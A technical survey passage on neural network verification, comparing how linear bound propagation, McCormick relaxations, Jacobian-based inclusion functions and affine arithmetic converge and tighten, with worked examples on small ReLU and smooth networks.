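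| Radius | ReLU, centre $(0.5,0.25)$ | ReLU, centre $(0,0)$ | Softplus, centre $(0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.844 | 2 | 0.868 |
| 0.5 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.062 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.004 |

On boxes centred at $(0.5,0.25)$, both neurons are unstable at radius 0.5, with relaxation widths of 0.219 and 0.469. At radius 0.25 only the second is unstable, and at radius 0.125 and below, neither is. The gap is then zero, whereas with softplus it is still 0.0145 at radius 0.125.

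At the origin, both neurons are at their kinks. On a box of any radius $r$, each pre-activation interval is $[-2r,2r]$, each relaxation width is $r$, and the gap is $2r$. Halving $r$ halves the ReLU gap and reduces the softplus gap to roughly a quarter.

The first column alone does not show that the bounds converge faster than linearly in general. Its gap falls by a factor of 3.7 from radius 0.5 to 0.25, which would correspond to an order of about 1.9. But the radius at which the gap reaches zero depends on the distance from the centre to the nearest kink, and some boxes of any given size contain a kink, so no single constant would satisfy the inequality for order 2.

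No pair of affine bounds has a smaller gap at the origin than the $2r$ that parallel lines achieve. The network's values at $(r,r)$ and $(-r,-r)$ are $2r$ and 0, and an affine upper bound must be at least that large at both points. Its value at the origin is the average of its values at these two points, so it is at least $r$. The network's values at $(r,-r)$ and $(-r,r)$ are $-2r$ and 0, so by the same averaging, any affine lower bound is at most $-r$ at the origin.

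The excess width is zero on these boxes, because the two maps, $x_2+r$ and $x_2-r$, give the output interval $[-2r,2r]$, which is exactly the true range. For boxes with centre $(2r,r)$ and radius $r$, however, the gap and the excess width both equal $0.75r$. The original example is the case $r=0.25$. Since the network has no biases, shrinking the input by some factor shrinks the gap and the excess width by the same factor. So the excess width also has an order of exactly 1 in the worst case.

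The effect of a linear rate depends on how many boxes contain a kink. Divide the square $[-1,1]^2$ into $k\times k$ equal boxes with $k$ even. The kinks of $N$ lie on the two diagonals, which pass through the interiors of $2k$ boxes. Each of these boxes has a gap of $1/k$, and the others have a gap of zero. The average gap is therefore $2/k^2$, which falls quadratically, while the largest gap falls linearly. With $k=10$ the largest gap is 0.1 and the average is 0.02. With $k=100$ the largest is 0.01 and the average is 0.0002.

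### What the order means in global optimisation

The theory of convergence orders comes largely from global optimisation, which searches for the lowest value of a function and proves that no lower one exists. The standard method, branch-and-bound, splits the domain into boxes, computes a lower bound on each, and discards every box whose lower bound exceeds the best value found so far. According to Shao and Scott, the bounds need at least first-order pointwise convergence for the search to end after finitely many steps. Second-order convergence can eliminate the cluster effect, in which many tiny boxes accumulate near the minimum.

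A rough count explains the difference. Suppose the function rises from its minimum like $c\,d^2$ with distance $d$, and the lower bound on a box of width $w$ is too low by $\tau w^{\alpha}$. The program cannot discard boxes where $c\,d^2$ is smaller than this error. These boxes fill a ball of radius about $\sqrt{\tau/c}\;w^{\alpha/2}$, so in $n$ dimensions their number is proportional to $(\tau/c)^{n/2}\,w^{n(\alpha/2-1)}$. This number does not depend on $w$ when $\alpha=2$, but with $\alpha=1$ and two inputs, making the boxes a hundred times narrower leaves a hundred times as many boxes that cannot be discarded.

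For ReLU networks, fewer boxes survive than the first-order bounds suggest. An isolated minimum inside the domain must lie on a kink, because an affine piece with a nonzero slope always has a lower point nearby. The function rises like $c\,d$ with distance $d$ from this minimum, so the surviving boxes lie within a distance of $\tau w/c$. Their number, about $(\tau/c)^n$, again does not depend on $w$. It can still be very large if the network approximates a smooth bowl with many small facets, since the facets near the bottom are almost flat and $c$ is small.

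### McCormick relaxations

Optimisation programs often use a convex function below $f$ and a concave function above it instead of two affine maps. McCormick relaxations build these functions step by step from the sums, products and compositions in a formula. Zha and colleagues describe them as fast to compute and quadratically convergent under mild regularity assumptions.

Tangent planes to the two functions of a McCormick relaxation are affine bounds for $f$. Najman and Mitsos (2017), in *Tighter McCormick Relaxations through Subgradient Propagation*, use these bounds to tighten intervals inside a calculation. For $z-z^2$ on $[-0.5,1]$, ordinary interval arithmetic gives $[-1.5,1]$. The convex relaxation is the line $0.5z-0.5$, and the concave relaxation is the function itself, whose tangent at the midpoint is $0.5z+0.0625$. The two lines give $[-0.75,0.5625]$, while the true range is $[-0.75,0.25]$.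 The gap between the lines is 0.5625, which equals $M(u-l)^2/8$ with $M=2$. CROWN's approach to a concave activation would use the same chord and parallel tangent.

If $f$ is smooth, replacing the relaxation by its tangent plane at the centre $p$ of the box preserves order 2. Suppose that the convex relaxation stays within $\varepsilon$ of some affine function, and let $q$ be the difference, so that $q$ is convex and $|q|\le\varepsilon$. Let $s$ be the slope of a tangent plane to $q$ at $p$. For any $x$ in the box, the mirror point $2p-x$ is also in the box, and convexity gives

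$$q(2p-x)\ge q(p)-s^{\top}(x-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad s^{\top}(x-p)\ge q(p)-q(2p-x)\ge-2\varepsilon.$$

The tangent plane is therefore never below $-3\varepsilon$, and its distance from $q$ is at most $4\varepsilon$. For a smooth function, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $w^2$, because the function differs from its own tangent plane at $p$ by at most a multiple of $w^2$, and the relaxation differs from the function by at most another multiple of $w^2$. The same argument works for the concave relaxation.

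*Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) applies McCormick relaxations to networks with hyperbolic tangent activations, using the tightest convex and concave bounds (envelopes) for each activation. The paper proves that the resulting relaxations of the whole network have continuous first derivatives, which McCormick relaxations generally lack. The optimiser works only with the network's inputs as variables, not its neurons. For a network with 47 hidden neurons, this reduced the number of variables from 101 to 2 and the computing time by a factor of more than 190.

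They also tried writing the hyperbolic tangent in four equivalent ways, for example as $1-2/(e^{2x}+1)$, and relaxing the exponentials and fractions instead. All four gave looser relaxations and longer solution times than the envelopes. Each formula uses only smooth operations, so the gap closes at the same order as with the envelopes, and only the constant differs.

### When order 2 survives composition

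Zha and colleagues study superposition relaxations, in which each bound is a sum of functions of one input each. Affine maps are a special case, with a straight line for every input. Curved summands can follow the function more closely. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$ on $[0.2,1]^2$, for instance, the paper gives the bounds

$$(x_1+0.2)^2+(x_2+0.2)^2-0.16\ \le\ (x_1+x_2)^2\ \le\ 2x_1^2+2x_2^2.$$

The curved bounds give the exact range, $[0.16,4]$, while the affine bounds (the chord and the parallel tangent) give $[-0.48,4]$. But the affine bounds have a smaller maximum gap, because their gap is 0.64 everywhere, while the gap between the curved bounds rises from 0 at the lower corner to 1.28 at the upper corner.

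By the main convergence theorem, the bounds on a composition $\varphi(g(x))$ have pointwise order at least 2 if the bounds on $g$ do and $\varphi$ is monotone, is convex or concave, and has a Lipschitz-continuous derivative. The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is the error in the bounds on $g$, multiplied by at most the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$. The second comes from relaxing $\varphi$ and is at most proportional to the square of the width of $g$'s computed range. That width is in turn proportional to the width of the box. Addition preserves the lower of the two orders, so the theorem covers a whole network if every activation satisfies these conditions on $\varphi$.

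The hyperbolic tangent is neither convex nor concave, but one can write it as

$$\tanh z=\max\{\tanh z,\,z\}+\min\{\tanh z-z,\,0\}.$$

The first term is convex and the second concave, and their derivatives have no jumps, so the convergence order remains 2. However, the split loosens the bounds, and for $\tanh(x_1+x_2)$ on $[-0.5,1]^2$ the upper bound no longer has the correct maximum. Intersecting the relaxation with the known range restores the correct maximum, but this step adds another min or max, whose kink can reduce the order below 2. In the example, it also loosens the upper bound near the lower corner.

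ReLU fails the condition because its derivative jumps at zero. Zha and colleagues show the consequence for $|x_1+x_2|$ by shrinking the square $[-1,2]^2$ by a factor $\rho$ towards several points. The error falls in proportion to $\rho$ when the square shrinks towards the origin, which lies on the kink. When it shrinks towards $(1,1)$ or $(-0.5,-0.5)$, the relaxation becomes exact once the square is small enough. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$, the error falls in proportion to $\rho^2$ even at the origin, although the construction there adds relaxations of $\min\{x_1+x_2,0\}^2$ and $\max\{x_1+x_2,0\}^2$, whose second derivatives jump. A jump in the second derivative therefore doesn't lower the order, and an activation such as $\max(0,z)^2$ would keep order 2 on any bounded region.

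### A test on a ReLU network

Zha and colleagues also compare MATLAB's "peaks" function with a ReLU network that approximates it. The function is smooth, combines polynomials and exponentials, and has several hills and valleys on $[-3,3]^2$. The network has four hidden layers of 40 neurons each and was trained on a $600\times600$ grid. For both the function and the network, they shrink the domain towards the global maximum and plot the error against $\rho$ on logarithmic axes, where a slope of 1 or 2 corresponds to order 1 or 2.

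For the original function, superposition relaxations with piecewise-linear summands converge quadratically in both the pointwise and the Hausdorff sense. With piecewise-constant summands, the error follows the same curve on wide domains, but convergence becomes linear on narrow ones because a piecewise-constant function can represent even the input $x_1$ only to within the width of a step. With a finer grid, this change still occurs, but on narrower domains.

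For the ReLU network, superposition and McCormick relaxations lose their quadratic order in both senses, which Zha and colleagues attribute to the kinks. The test point matters because the network's maximum, near $(-0.015,1.618)$, is inside the domain. An isolated maximum or minimum there has to lie on a kink, so the experiment measures convergence where it is slowest. At a typical point away from the kinks, one would expect the error to vanish on small domains, as it does for $|x_1+x_2|$. The comparison also changes more than the smoothness, because one function is a short formula and the other is a network with 160 neurons. A hyperbolic tangent network of the same size would separate the effect of the kinks from that of depth.

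The convergence order also doesn't predict the error on wide domains. On the full square the peaks function ranges from $-6.55$ to $8.11$, but both kinds of relaxation overestimate this range by 1,300 to 2,600. The formula uses its inputs many times, so the dependency problem inflates the constant. For the ReLU network on the full square, the McCormick error is more than twice the superposition error. Superposition's advantage first grows as the domain shrinks, then decreases once $\rho$ falls below about 0.01.

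The piecewise-linear superposition relaxation is tighter but takes 5,750 microseconds to compute, compared with 37 for a McCormick relaxation of the network, or 181 with the slopes needed for a tangent plane. However, one superposition calculation gives a relaxation that holds on the whole domain, while a McCormick calculation gives values at a single point.

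## Other constructions: derivative bounds and affine arithmetic

Back-substitution needs a pair of lines for every nonlinear step. An older approach from interval analysis instead bounds the function's derivatives on the box, then combines those bounds with the function's value at one point to bound the function over the whole box. This works for any differentiable function, so it applies to a vehicle's equations of motion as well as to the network that steers the vehicle.

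### Expanding around a centre or a corner

Let $J(z)$ be the Jacobian of $f$, the matrix of its partial derivatives at $z$, and suppose that $\underline{J}\le J(z)\le\overline{J}$ holds entry by entry on the box. Pick a point $c$ in the box. The segment from $c$ to any other point $z$ stays inside the box, and integrating the derivative along it gives

$$f(z)=f(c)+\Bigl(\int_0^1 J\bigl(c+t(z-c)\bigr)\,dt\Bigr)(z-c).$$

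The integral is an average of Jacobians, so its entries also lie between $\underline{J}$ and $\overline{J}$. Interval arithmetic then yields an inclusion function:

$$F=f(c)+[\underline{J},\overline{J}]\,\bigl([\underline{x},\overline{x}]-c\bigr).$$

With the midpoint of the box as $c$, this is the centred form. Jafarpour and colleagues propose a cornered form, with $c=\underline{x}$. Every coordinate of $z-\underline{x}$ is then nonnegative, so the larger derivative always gives the larger value, and

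$$f(\underline{x})+\underline{J}(z-\underline{x})\ \le\ f(z)\ \le\ f(\underline{x})+\overline{J}(z-\underline{x}).$$

These are two affine bounds. Putting each coordinate at its worse end gives the output interval

$$\underline{F}=f(\underline{x})+\underline{J}^{-}(\overline{x}-\underline{x}),\qquad \overline{F}=f(\underline{x})+\overline{J}^{+}(\overline{x}-\underline{x}).$$

The upper bound from the centred form has a kink at the centre $c$, because $z-c$ changes sign there. To get affine bounds instead, one can use the midpoints of the derivative intervals as slopes and cover the remaining uncertainty with a constant.

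The expansion works from any corner, and a program can intersect the resulting intervals. Their intersection is the minimal interval if the derivative bounds prove that $f$ is monotone. If $\underline{J}\ge0$, then $\underline{J}^{-}=0$, and the lower corner gives the lower bound $f(\underline{x})$, which is the true minimum. Likewise, the upper corner gives the true maximum, $f(\overline{x})$. If $f$ decreases in some coordinates, the two corners swap their values in those coordinates.

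For $x^3$ on $[-1,1]$, the derivative lies in $[0,3]$. The centred form gives $[-3,3]$, while expanding about the left and right ends gives $[-1,5]$ and $[-5,1]$, which intersect in the true range, $[-1,1]$. For $x^2$, which is not monotone on this interval, the centred form is tighter. It gives $[-2,2]$, while expanding about either end gives $[-3,5]$.

All these forms are thin, because on a single-point box the Jacobian interval is multiplied by zero. Harapanahalli and colleagues add in their paper on forward invariance that Jacobian-based inclusion functions are monotone if the bounds on the Jacobian are monotone. But $c$ must be chosen consistently. If a program expands $x^2$ around the midpoint on $[-1,1]$ but around the right end on the smaller interval $[-0.9,1]$, the output grows from $[-2,2]$ to $[-2.8,4.42]$.

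### Widening one coordinate at a time

The Jacobian bounds so far allow every coordinate to vary at once, which is more than the expansion needs. With two inputs, one can go from $c$ to $z$ by changing first $x_1$ and then $x_2$:

$$f(z)-f(c)=\bigl[f(z_1,c_2)-f(c_1,c_2)\bigr]+\bigl[f(z_1,z_2)-f(z_1,c_2)\bigr].$$

During the first change $x_2$ stays at $c_2$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ needs bounds only on that slice of the box, while the derivative with respect to $x_2$ needs bounds on the whole box. A smaller region allows a narrower derivative interval, and Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the mixed cornered form is never looser than the plain one. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) generalises the mixed form to any centre and any order of the coordinates.

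Jafarpour and colleagues compare five methods on the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\bigl((x_1+x_2)^2,\ x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2\bigr)$$

and the box $[-0.1,0.1]^2$, averaging runtimes over 10,000 runs.

| Method | First output | Second output | Runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | $[0,0.04]$ | $[-0.22,0.22]$ | 1.93 |
| Centred | $[-0.08,0.08]$ | $[-0.24,0.24]$ | 16.4 |
| Mixed centred | $[-0.06,0.06]$ | $[-0.22,0.22]$ | 83.8 |
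| Cornered | $[-0.12,0.16]$ | $[-0.18,0.22]$ | 62.4 |
| Mixed cornered | $[-0.08,0.08]$ | $[-0.18,0.22]$ | 228 |
| True range | $[0,0.04]$ | $[-0.18,0.22]$ | |

The cornered rows combine several corners; the lower corner alone would give $[-0.12,0.20]$ and $[-0.18,0.30]$. (For the mixed cornered form, working through all four corners by hand gives an upper end of 0.12 for the first output instead of the published 0.08.)

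No single method gives the tightest interval for both outputs. The natural inclusion function is exact for the first, as it was for the factored form of $(x+1)^2$. The second output's derivatives lie in $[0.8,1.2]$, so it increases in both inputs and the cornered forms are exact for it. Intersecting the natural and cornered intervals gives the true range of both outputs and takes less time than either mixed form.

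The runtimes depend heavily on the software. *immrax* uses JAX, a Python framework that compiles numerical code, and its mixed centred form took 69 microseconds against 86 for the plain one. The mixed form replaces some intervals with single numbers, which saves arithmetic once the code is compiled. *immrax* reports $[-0.24,0.24]$ for the mixed form's second output, not $[-0.22,0.22]$, probably because a misprinted index in the code multiplies the second input by a nonexistent third one. JAX substitutes the last existing entry, so the function would become $x_1+x_2+2x_2^2$, which does give $\pm0.24$.

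### Bounding the Jacobian of a network

The Jacobian of a network is the chain-rule product from the proof of thinness, in which weight matrices alternate with the activations' derivatives $\sigma'(z)$. The simplest way to bound it is to compute pre-activation intervals with IBP or CROWN, find the range of $\sigma'$ over each interval, and multiply the matrices in interval arithmetic from the output back to the input. For ReLU, the range is 0 if the neuron is off, 1 if it is on, and $[0,1]$ if it is unstable.

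Interval multiplication does not account for dependencies between Jacobian entries, so the bounds loosen with depth. *RecurJac* (2018) computes lower and upper bounds for each entry recursively and avoids the worst-case estimate for entries whose sign is known. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) extend the network's computational graph with the chain-rule computation and run back-substitution through the whole graph.

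The new nonlinear step is the product $y\delta$ of an entry $y\in[L,U]$ from the later layers' Jacobian and a ReLU derivative $\delta$. At an unstable neuron $\delta$ lies in $[0,1]$, so

$$\min(y,0)\ \le\ y\delta\ \le\ \max(y,0).$$

The right-hand side is ReLU applied to $y$, so if $y$ can take both signs, the chord from $(L,0)$ to $(U,U)$ is again the best upper line. Shi and colleagues use linear bounds in $y$ where *RecurJac* uses constants, and they show that *RecurJac* is a special case of their method with looser relaxations. To get a Lipschitz constant on the box, they bound the largest sum of absolute values in a row of $J$. On tiny networks their results were comparable to those of exact methods, and their method also handled convolutional networks too large for earlier methods.

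*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the Jacobian by affine functions of the input. A control barrier function assigns a number to every state of a system. Every state with a nonnegative number must be safe, and some permitted control must keep the number nonnegative from that state onward. Checking this requires the function's gradient, because the gradient determines how the number changes as the system moves.

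Their method first encloses each activation's derivative between two lines in the pre-activation. It then combines the layers from last to first, which requires bounds on products $ab$ of Jacobian entries. If $a\ge\underline{a}$ and $b\ge\underline{b}$, then $(a-\underline{a})(b-\underline{b})\ge0$, and hence

$$ab\ \ge\ \underline{a}\,b+a\,\underline{b}-\underline{a}\,\underline{b}.$$

The upper endpoints of $a$ and $b$ give a second lower bound on $ab$, $\overline{a}b+a\overline{b}-\overline{a}\overline{b}$. These two lower bounds are the McCormick relaxations of a product. Any weighted average of them is also valid, and the experiments use equal weights. Replacing $a$ and $b$ in the bound with their own affine bounds, chosen by the signs of their coefficients, keeps the result affine.

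Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and split each inconclusive one along its longest edge. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas, on networks with hyperbolic tangent activations. On two benchmarks with two 64-neuron layers, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 for dReal. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, it took 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. Splitting can still be slow. One benchmark took 36 minutes and more than three million regions, although its network had only two 64-neuron layers.

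### Quadratic for smooth networks, linear at a kink

The gap of a Jacobian-based bound depends on the width of the derivative intervals. For the centred form with midpoint slopes, the two affine maps for output $i$ are parallel, with a gap of

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\bigl(\overline{J}_{ij}-\underline{J}_{ij}\bigr)\bigl(\overline{x}_j-\underline{x}_j\bigr).$$

If every derivative interval is at most $Kw$ wide on a box of width $w$, the gap is at most $nKw^2/2$ for $n$ inputs. The gap and the excess width then both have convergence order 2. The cornered form's gap is zero at its corner and rises to twice the centred gap at the opposite corner, so its order is also 2.

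Networks with smooth activations satisfy this condition. The pre-activation intervals shrink in proportion to $w$ even with IBP, and if $\sigma''$ is bounded, so do the intervals for $\sigma'$ and the products built from them. But the constant is larger than with linear relaxations. For a single neuron with $|\sigma''|\le M$, the centred gap can reach $Mw^2/2$, which is four times the bound for a chord and a parallel tangent on a convex piece.

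The function $z-z^2$ on $[1-r,1+r]$ shows how the centred form improves on natural interval evaluation. Natural evaluation gives an excess width of $4r$ because of the dependency problem, while the centred form gives $4r^2$. For $r=0.01$, these excess widths are 0.04 and 0.0004. If $r\le\tfrac12$, the function is decreasing on the interval, so the cornered form has no excess width.

For ReLU, the derivative interval does not shrink as the input interval shrinks around the kink. Shi and colleagues keep the expansion valid for ReLU networks by using Clarke's generalised derivative, which is the whole interval $[0,1]$ at the kink. On $[-r,r]$ the centred form gives the lines $\tfrac12z\pm\tfrac12r$. Their gap is $r$, twice that of the parallel lines in Fast-Lin. Halving the interval only halves the gap, so the convergence order is 1. If every neuron is stable, the Jacobian is constant on the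 box and the affine maps equal the network.

The two-input network $N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ shows how differently these forms can behave at a kink. On the box with centre $(0.5,0.25)$ and radius 0.25, the first neuron is on and the second is unstable, so $\partial N/\partial x_1$ lies in $[0,1]$ and $\partial N/\partial x_2$ lies in $[1,2]$.

| Method | Output interval | Largest gap |
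|---|---|---|
| Back-substitution with parallel lines | $[-0.125,1.0625]$ | 0.1875 |
| Centred | $[-0.25,1.25]$ | 0.5 |
| Mixed centred, $x_1$ first | $[0,1]$ | 0.25 |
| Mixed centred, $x_2$ first | $[-0.25,1.25]$ | 0.25 |
| Cornered, lower and upper corner | $[0,1]$ | 1 for each pair |

The true range is $[0,1]$, so two of the Jacobian-based forms give tighter output intervals than back-substitution. The cornered form is exact because both derivatives are nonnegative. In the mixed form, fixing $x_2=0.25$ makes the second neuron stable while $x_1$ varies, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero. Starting with $x_2$ does not improve the interval in this way. But back-substitution has the smallest gap, so its maps follow the network more closely.

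The cornered form needs only two corners for a monotone function. In general, a box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, far too many to try when the input is an image.

### Carrying noise symbols through the network

Affine arithmetic starts from the dependency problem instead of the derivative. It writes every quantity as

$$a_0+a_1t_1+\dots+a_mt_m,\qquad t_i\in[-1,1],$$

where the noise symbols $t_i$ stand for independent sources of uncertainty. Two quantities that depend on the same input share its symbol, so the dependence cancels when they are subtracted. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* gives the example of $1+x+2y$ and $1-x-2y+z$, with all three variables in $[-1,1]$. Adding their intervals gives $[-5,9]$, while adding the expressions gives $2+z$, with range $[1,3]$.

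Linear layers are exact in this arithmetic. At an unstable ReLU neuron the program keeps a linear part and adds a new symbol for the error. If the pre-activation range is $[l,u]$, the parallel lines with slope $s=u/(u-l)$ and distance $\delta=-ul/(u-l)$ give

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=sz+\tfrac{\delta}{2}+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,t_{\text{new}}\quad\text{for some } t_{\text{new}}\in[-1,1].$$

For the two-input network, write $x_1=0.5+0.25t_1$ and $x_2=0.25+0.25t_2$. The unstable neuron has $s=0.75$ and $\delta=0.1875$, so

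$$N=0.46875+0.0625t_1+0.4375t_2-0.09375t_3.$$

The absolute values of the last three coefficients sum to 0.59375, which gives $[-0.125,1.0625]$, the same interval as back-substitution with parallel lines. The two methods always agree if they use the same lines. In the output, the coefficient of a neuron's symbol is half the neuron's relaxation width times its back-substituted coefficient. Letting all these symbols vary gives exactly the gap for parallel lines, $\sum_\ell|\Lambda^{(\ell)}|\delta^{(\ell)}$. Each layer's intervals therefore agree, and so do the next layer's lines.

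Affine arithmetic thus obtains the result in a single forward pass. Unlike the forward mode described earlier, which stores only bounds in terms of the input, it also tracks the relaxation errors. If two later neurons receive the same error and the output subtracts one neuron from the other, the error cancels. However, affine arithmetic needs one more symbol for every unstable neuron, so its runtime depends on the box.

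*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* multiplies the slope by a factor $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the error term to match. Setting $\tau=1$ gives the parallel relaxation, while $\tau=0$ removes the linear part and gives IBP. On $[-1,1]$, reducing $\tau$ from 1 to $\tfrac12$ narrows the computed output range from $[-0.5,1]$ to $[-0.25,1]$ but widens the gap between the linear bounds from 0.5 to 0.75. The paper recommends $\tau\approx u/(u-l)$ based on experiments. This choice narrows a single neuron's range, but in the two-input network it widens the output range to $[-0.219,1.109]$.

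### Doubletons and the 2024 experiments

The same paper tests doubleton arithmetic, which comes from programs that enclose the solutions of differential equations. A doubleton is a set of the form

$$\{x+Cr+Qq:\ r\in\mathbf{r},\ q\in\mathbf{q}\},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are boxes containing zero. The term $Cr$ tracks the linear dependence on the input, and $Qq$ collects the errors. A linear layer $L$ simply turns $C$ and $Q$ into $LC$ and $LQ$. After a nonlinear step the program folds the new errors into $\mathbf{q}$ instead of adding symbols, using a new coordinate system, often an orthogonal one. A good choice of axes limits the wrapping effect, and the number of error terms stays bounded. But the computation involves dense matrices, and its cost grows with the cube of the largest hidden layer's width.

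The experiments cover convolutional networks of three sizes and a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The images come from MNIST and Digits (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The study measures the width of the widest output interval for points near a decision boundary and averages it over the points. It plots these average widths on a logarithmic scale next to the box around the outputs of 1,000 random inputs.

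Affine and doubleton arithmetic gave nearly identical diameters, much smaller than those of IBP. The outputs were class probabilities, so IBP's intervals carried no information once they reached a width of 1, which they soon did. Training with IBP reduced the difference. On the medium and large networks for MNIST, the bounds from affine arithmetic were close to the sampled box. Random points in hundreds of dimensions rarely reach the extremes of a range, so the true overestimation may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

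Affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster than doubletons on large networks. Doubletons took unacceptably long even for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the paper recommends affine arithmetic. The only other method tested was IBP. Since affine arithmetic with $\tau=1$ gives the same bounds as parallel back-substitution, the results mainly confirm that keeping linear dependence is worthwhile. The paper also presents its approach as the first to control rounding errors, although Wang and colleagues had already rounded their bounds outward in 2018.

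### How the constructions compare

All these constructions are exact at a single point if the program recomputes them for that point. The table compares their other properties for a network with $k$ layers of $M$ neurons, $n$ inputs and $K$ outputs. The orders in the table are those of the pointwise gap.

| Construction | Order, smooth activations | Order at a ReLU kink | Order of the cost | Needs derivatives? |
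|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1 | 1 | $kM^2$ | No |
| CROWN | 2 | 1 | $k^2M^3$ | No |
| Centred, or cornered at one corner | 2 | 1 | $kKM^2$, with IBP intervals | Yes, generalised ones for ReLU |
| Mixed centred or cornered | 2 | 1 | Up to $n$ times the plain form | Yes, generalised ones for ReLU |
| Affine arithmetic | 2 | 1 | At most $knM^2+k^2M^3$ | No |
| Doubleton arithmetic | 2 | 1 | $kM^3$ | No |

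The entries without derivatives need only a linear approximation of each activation and a bound on its error.

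## Ways to tighten the bounds for a given perturbation

The gap closes as the box shrinks, but the application usually fixes the size of the box. For example, the size may be set by a sensor's known error or by the perturbation that a classifier must withstand to meet a safety requirement. If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can choose better bounding lines, divide the problem into pieces or relax several neurons together. Developers who can retrain the network can also look for weights that make its bounds tight.

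### Optimising the lower slopes

For an unstable ReLU neuron, every lower line $az$ with $0\le a\le1$ is valid. Fast-Lin and CROWN choose $a$ from the neuron's own interval, without regard to the rest of the network. The verifier α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables instead. If the vector $\alpha$ holds all the slopes, back-substitution gives an affine lower bound $g(\alpha)^\top x+h(\alpha)$ on the output. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, write the best bound of this kind on a set $X$ of inputs as

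$$\min_{x\in X}f(x)\ \ge\ \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \min_{x\in X}\ g(\alpha)^\top x+h(\alpha).$$

On a box, the worst-corner formula gives the inner minimum. The program uses projected gradient ascent for the outer maximum. It computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, then sets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.

The bounds are sound at every step of the search, because the proof for back-substitution requires only that each pair of lines encloses the activation on the neuron's interval. A poor search therefore gives looser bounds, but they are still valid.

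The function $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a minimum of 0 on $[-1,0.5]$. The lower bounds $a_1x$ and $-a_2x$ on the two ReLU terms add up to $(a_1-a_2)x$. CROWN's rule sets $a_1=0$ and $a_2=1$, which gives the line $-x$, whose minimum on the interval is $-0.5$, at $x=0.5$. The derivative of this minimum is $0.5$ with respect to $a_1$ and $-0.5$ with respect to $a_2$. With a step size of 0.5, the first step of gradient ascent changes the slopes to $a_1=0.25$ and $a_2=0.75$ and raises the minimum to $-0.25$. The second step changes both slopes to 0.5 and raises the minimum to 0, which matches the true minimum.

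With one hidden layer, the optimised bound is a minimum of functions that are affine in the slopes, so it is concave, and gradient ascent with suitable steps approaches the best slopes. In deeper networks, the slopes of different layers multiply, so the search may end at a local optimum. The slopes also affect the intervals of later hidden neurons. Su and Zhao explain that α-CROWN can adjust these intervals together with the final bound, whereas verifiers based on linear programming keep them fixed while solving for the output.

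Choosing the slope $a$ of the lower line freely does not improve a bound that uses the upper line, because the chord is already the best upper line. For example, take the network $N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on the box with centre $(0.5,0.25)$ and radius 0.25. Its only unstable neuron is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which has output weight $-1$, so the upper bound on the output uses the neuron's lower line and the lower bound uses its chord. The upper bound is $1.25-0.25a$, which equals the true maximum of 1 when $a=1$. The lower bound is $-0.125$ for every $a$.

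### Splitting the box or a neuron's interval

A verifier can also divide the problem into pieces and compute separate linear bounds for each piece. The smallest lower bound among the pieces is a valid lower bound for the whole problem. Branch-and-bound keeps dividing and bounding until it has verified every piece or found an input that violates the requirement. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) distinguishes between splitting the input box and splitting the range of an unstable ReLU neuron into its negative and positive parts.

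The benefit of splitting the input follows from the rates in the previous sections. For a smooth activation, the distance between the upper and lower lines is at most proportional to the square of the interval's width, so halving the interval reduces the distance to about a quarter. If a split shrinks a ReLU neuron's interval from $[-r,r]$ to $[-r/2,r/2]$, the kink stays in the centre and the distance only halves, from $r/2$ to $r/4$.

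Cutting the neuron's interval at the kink works much better. The neuron is then inactive on one piece and active on the other, so its relaxation has no error on either. Halving $[-1,3]$ at its midpoint, 1, instead leaves the kink inside $[-1,1]$, and the distance there falls only from 0.75 to 0.5.

The unstable neuron in the network $N$ has pre-activation $x_1-x_2$. Where this is nonnegative, $N=2x_2$, which is at least 0 on the box. Where it is nonpositive, $N=x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.25. Splitting on the sign of this pre-activation raises the lower bound from $-0.125$ to the true minimum, 0. It also certifies a positive margin at every radius below 0.25, the true limit, while parallel lines without splitting do so only up to a radius of 0.208.

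The upper end needs more care. On the piece where the neuron is off, $x_1+x_2$ rises to 1.25 at the corner $(0.75,0.5)$, but this corner does not belong to the piece, because $x_1-x_2$ is positive there. β-CROWN builds the condition into the bound. Since $x_2-x_1\ge0$ on the piece, every $\beta\ge0$ gives a valid inequality

$$N(x)\ \le\ x_1+x_2+\beta(x_2-x_1)=(1-\beta)x_1+(1+\beta)x_2.$$

With $\beta=1$, the right-hand side is $2x_2$, and its maximum over the whole box is 1, the correct value. The optimiser can tune $\beta$ together with the slopes, and back-substitution still only has to search a box rather than a box with a corner cut off.

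A ReLU network is affine on any piece where no neurons are unstable. Neuron splitting can therefore solve any such problem in principle, but $k$ unstable neurons may require $2^k$ pieces. It works best for small perturbations, which leave few neurons unstable.

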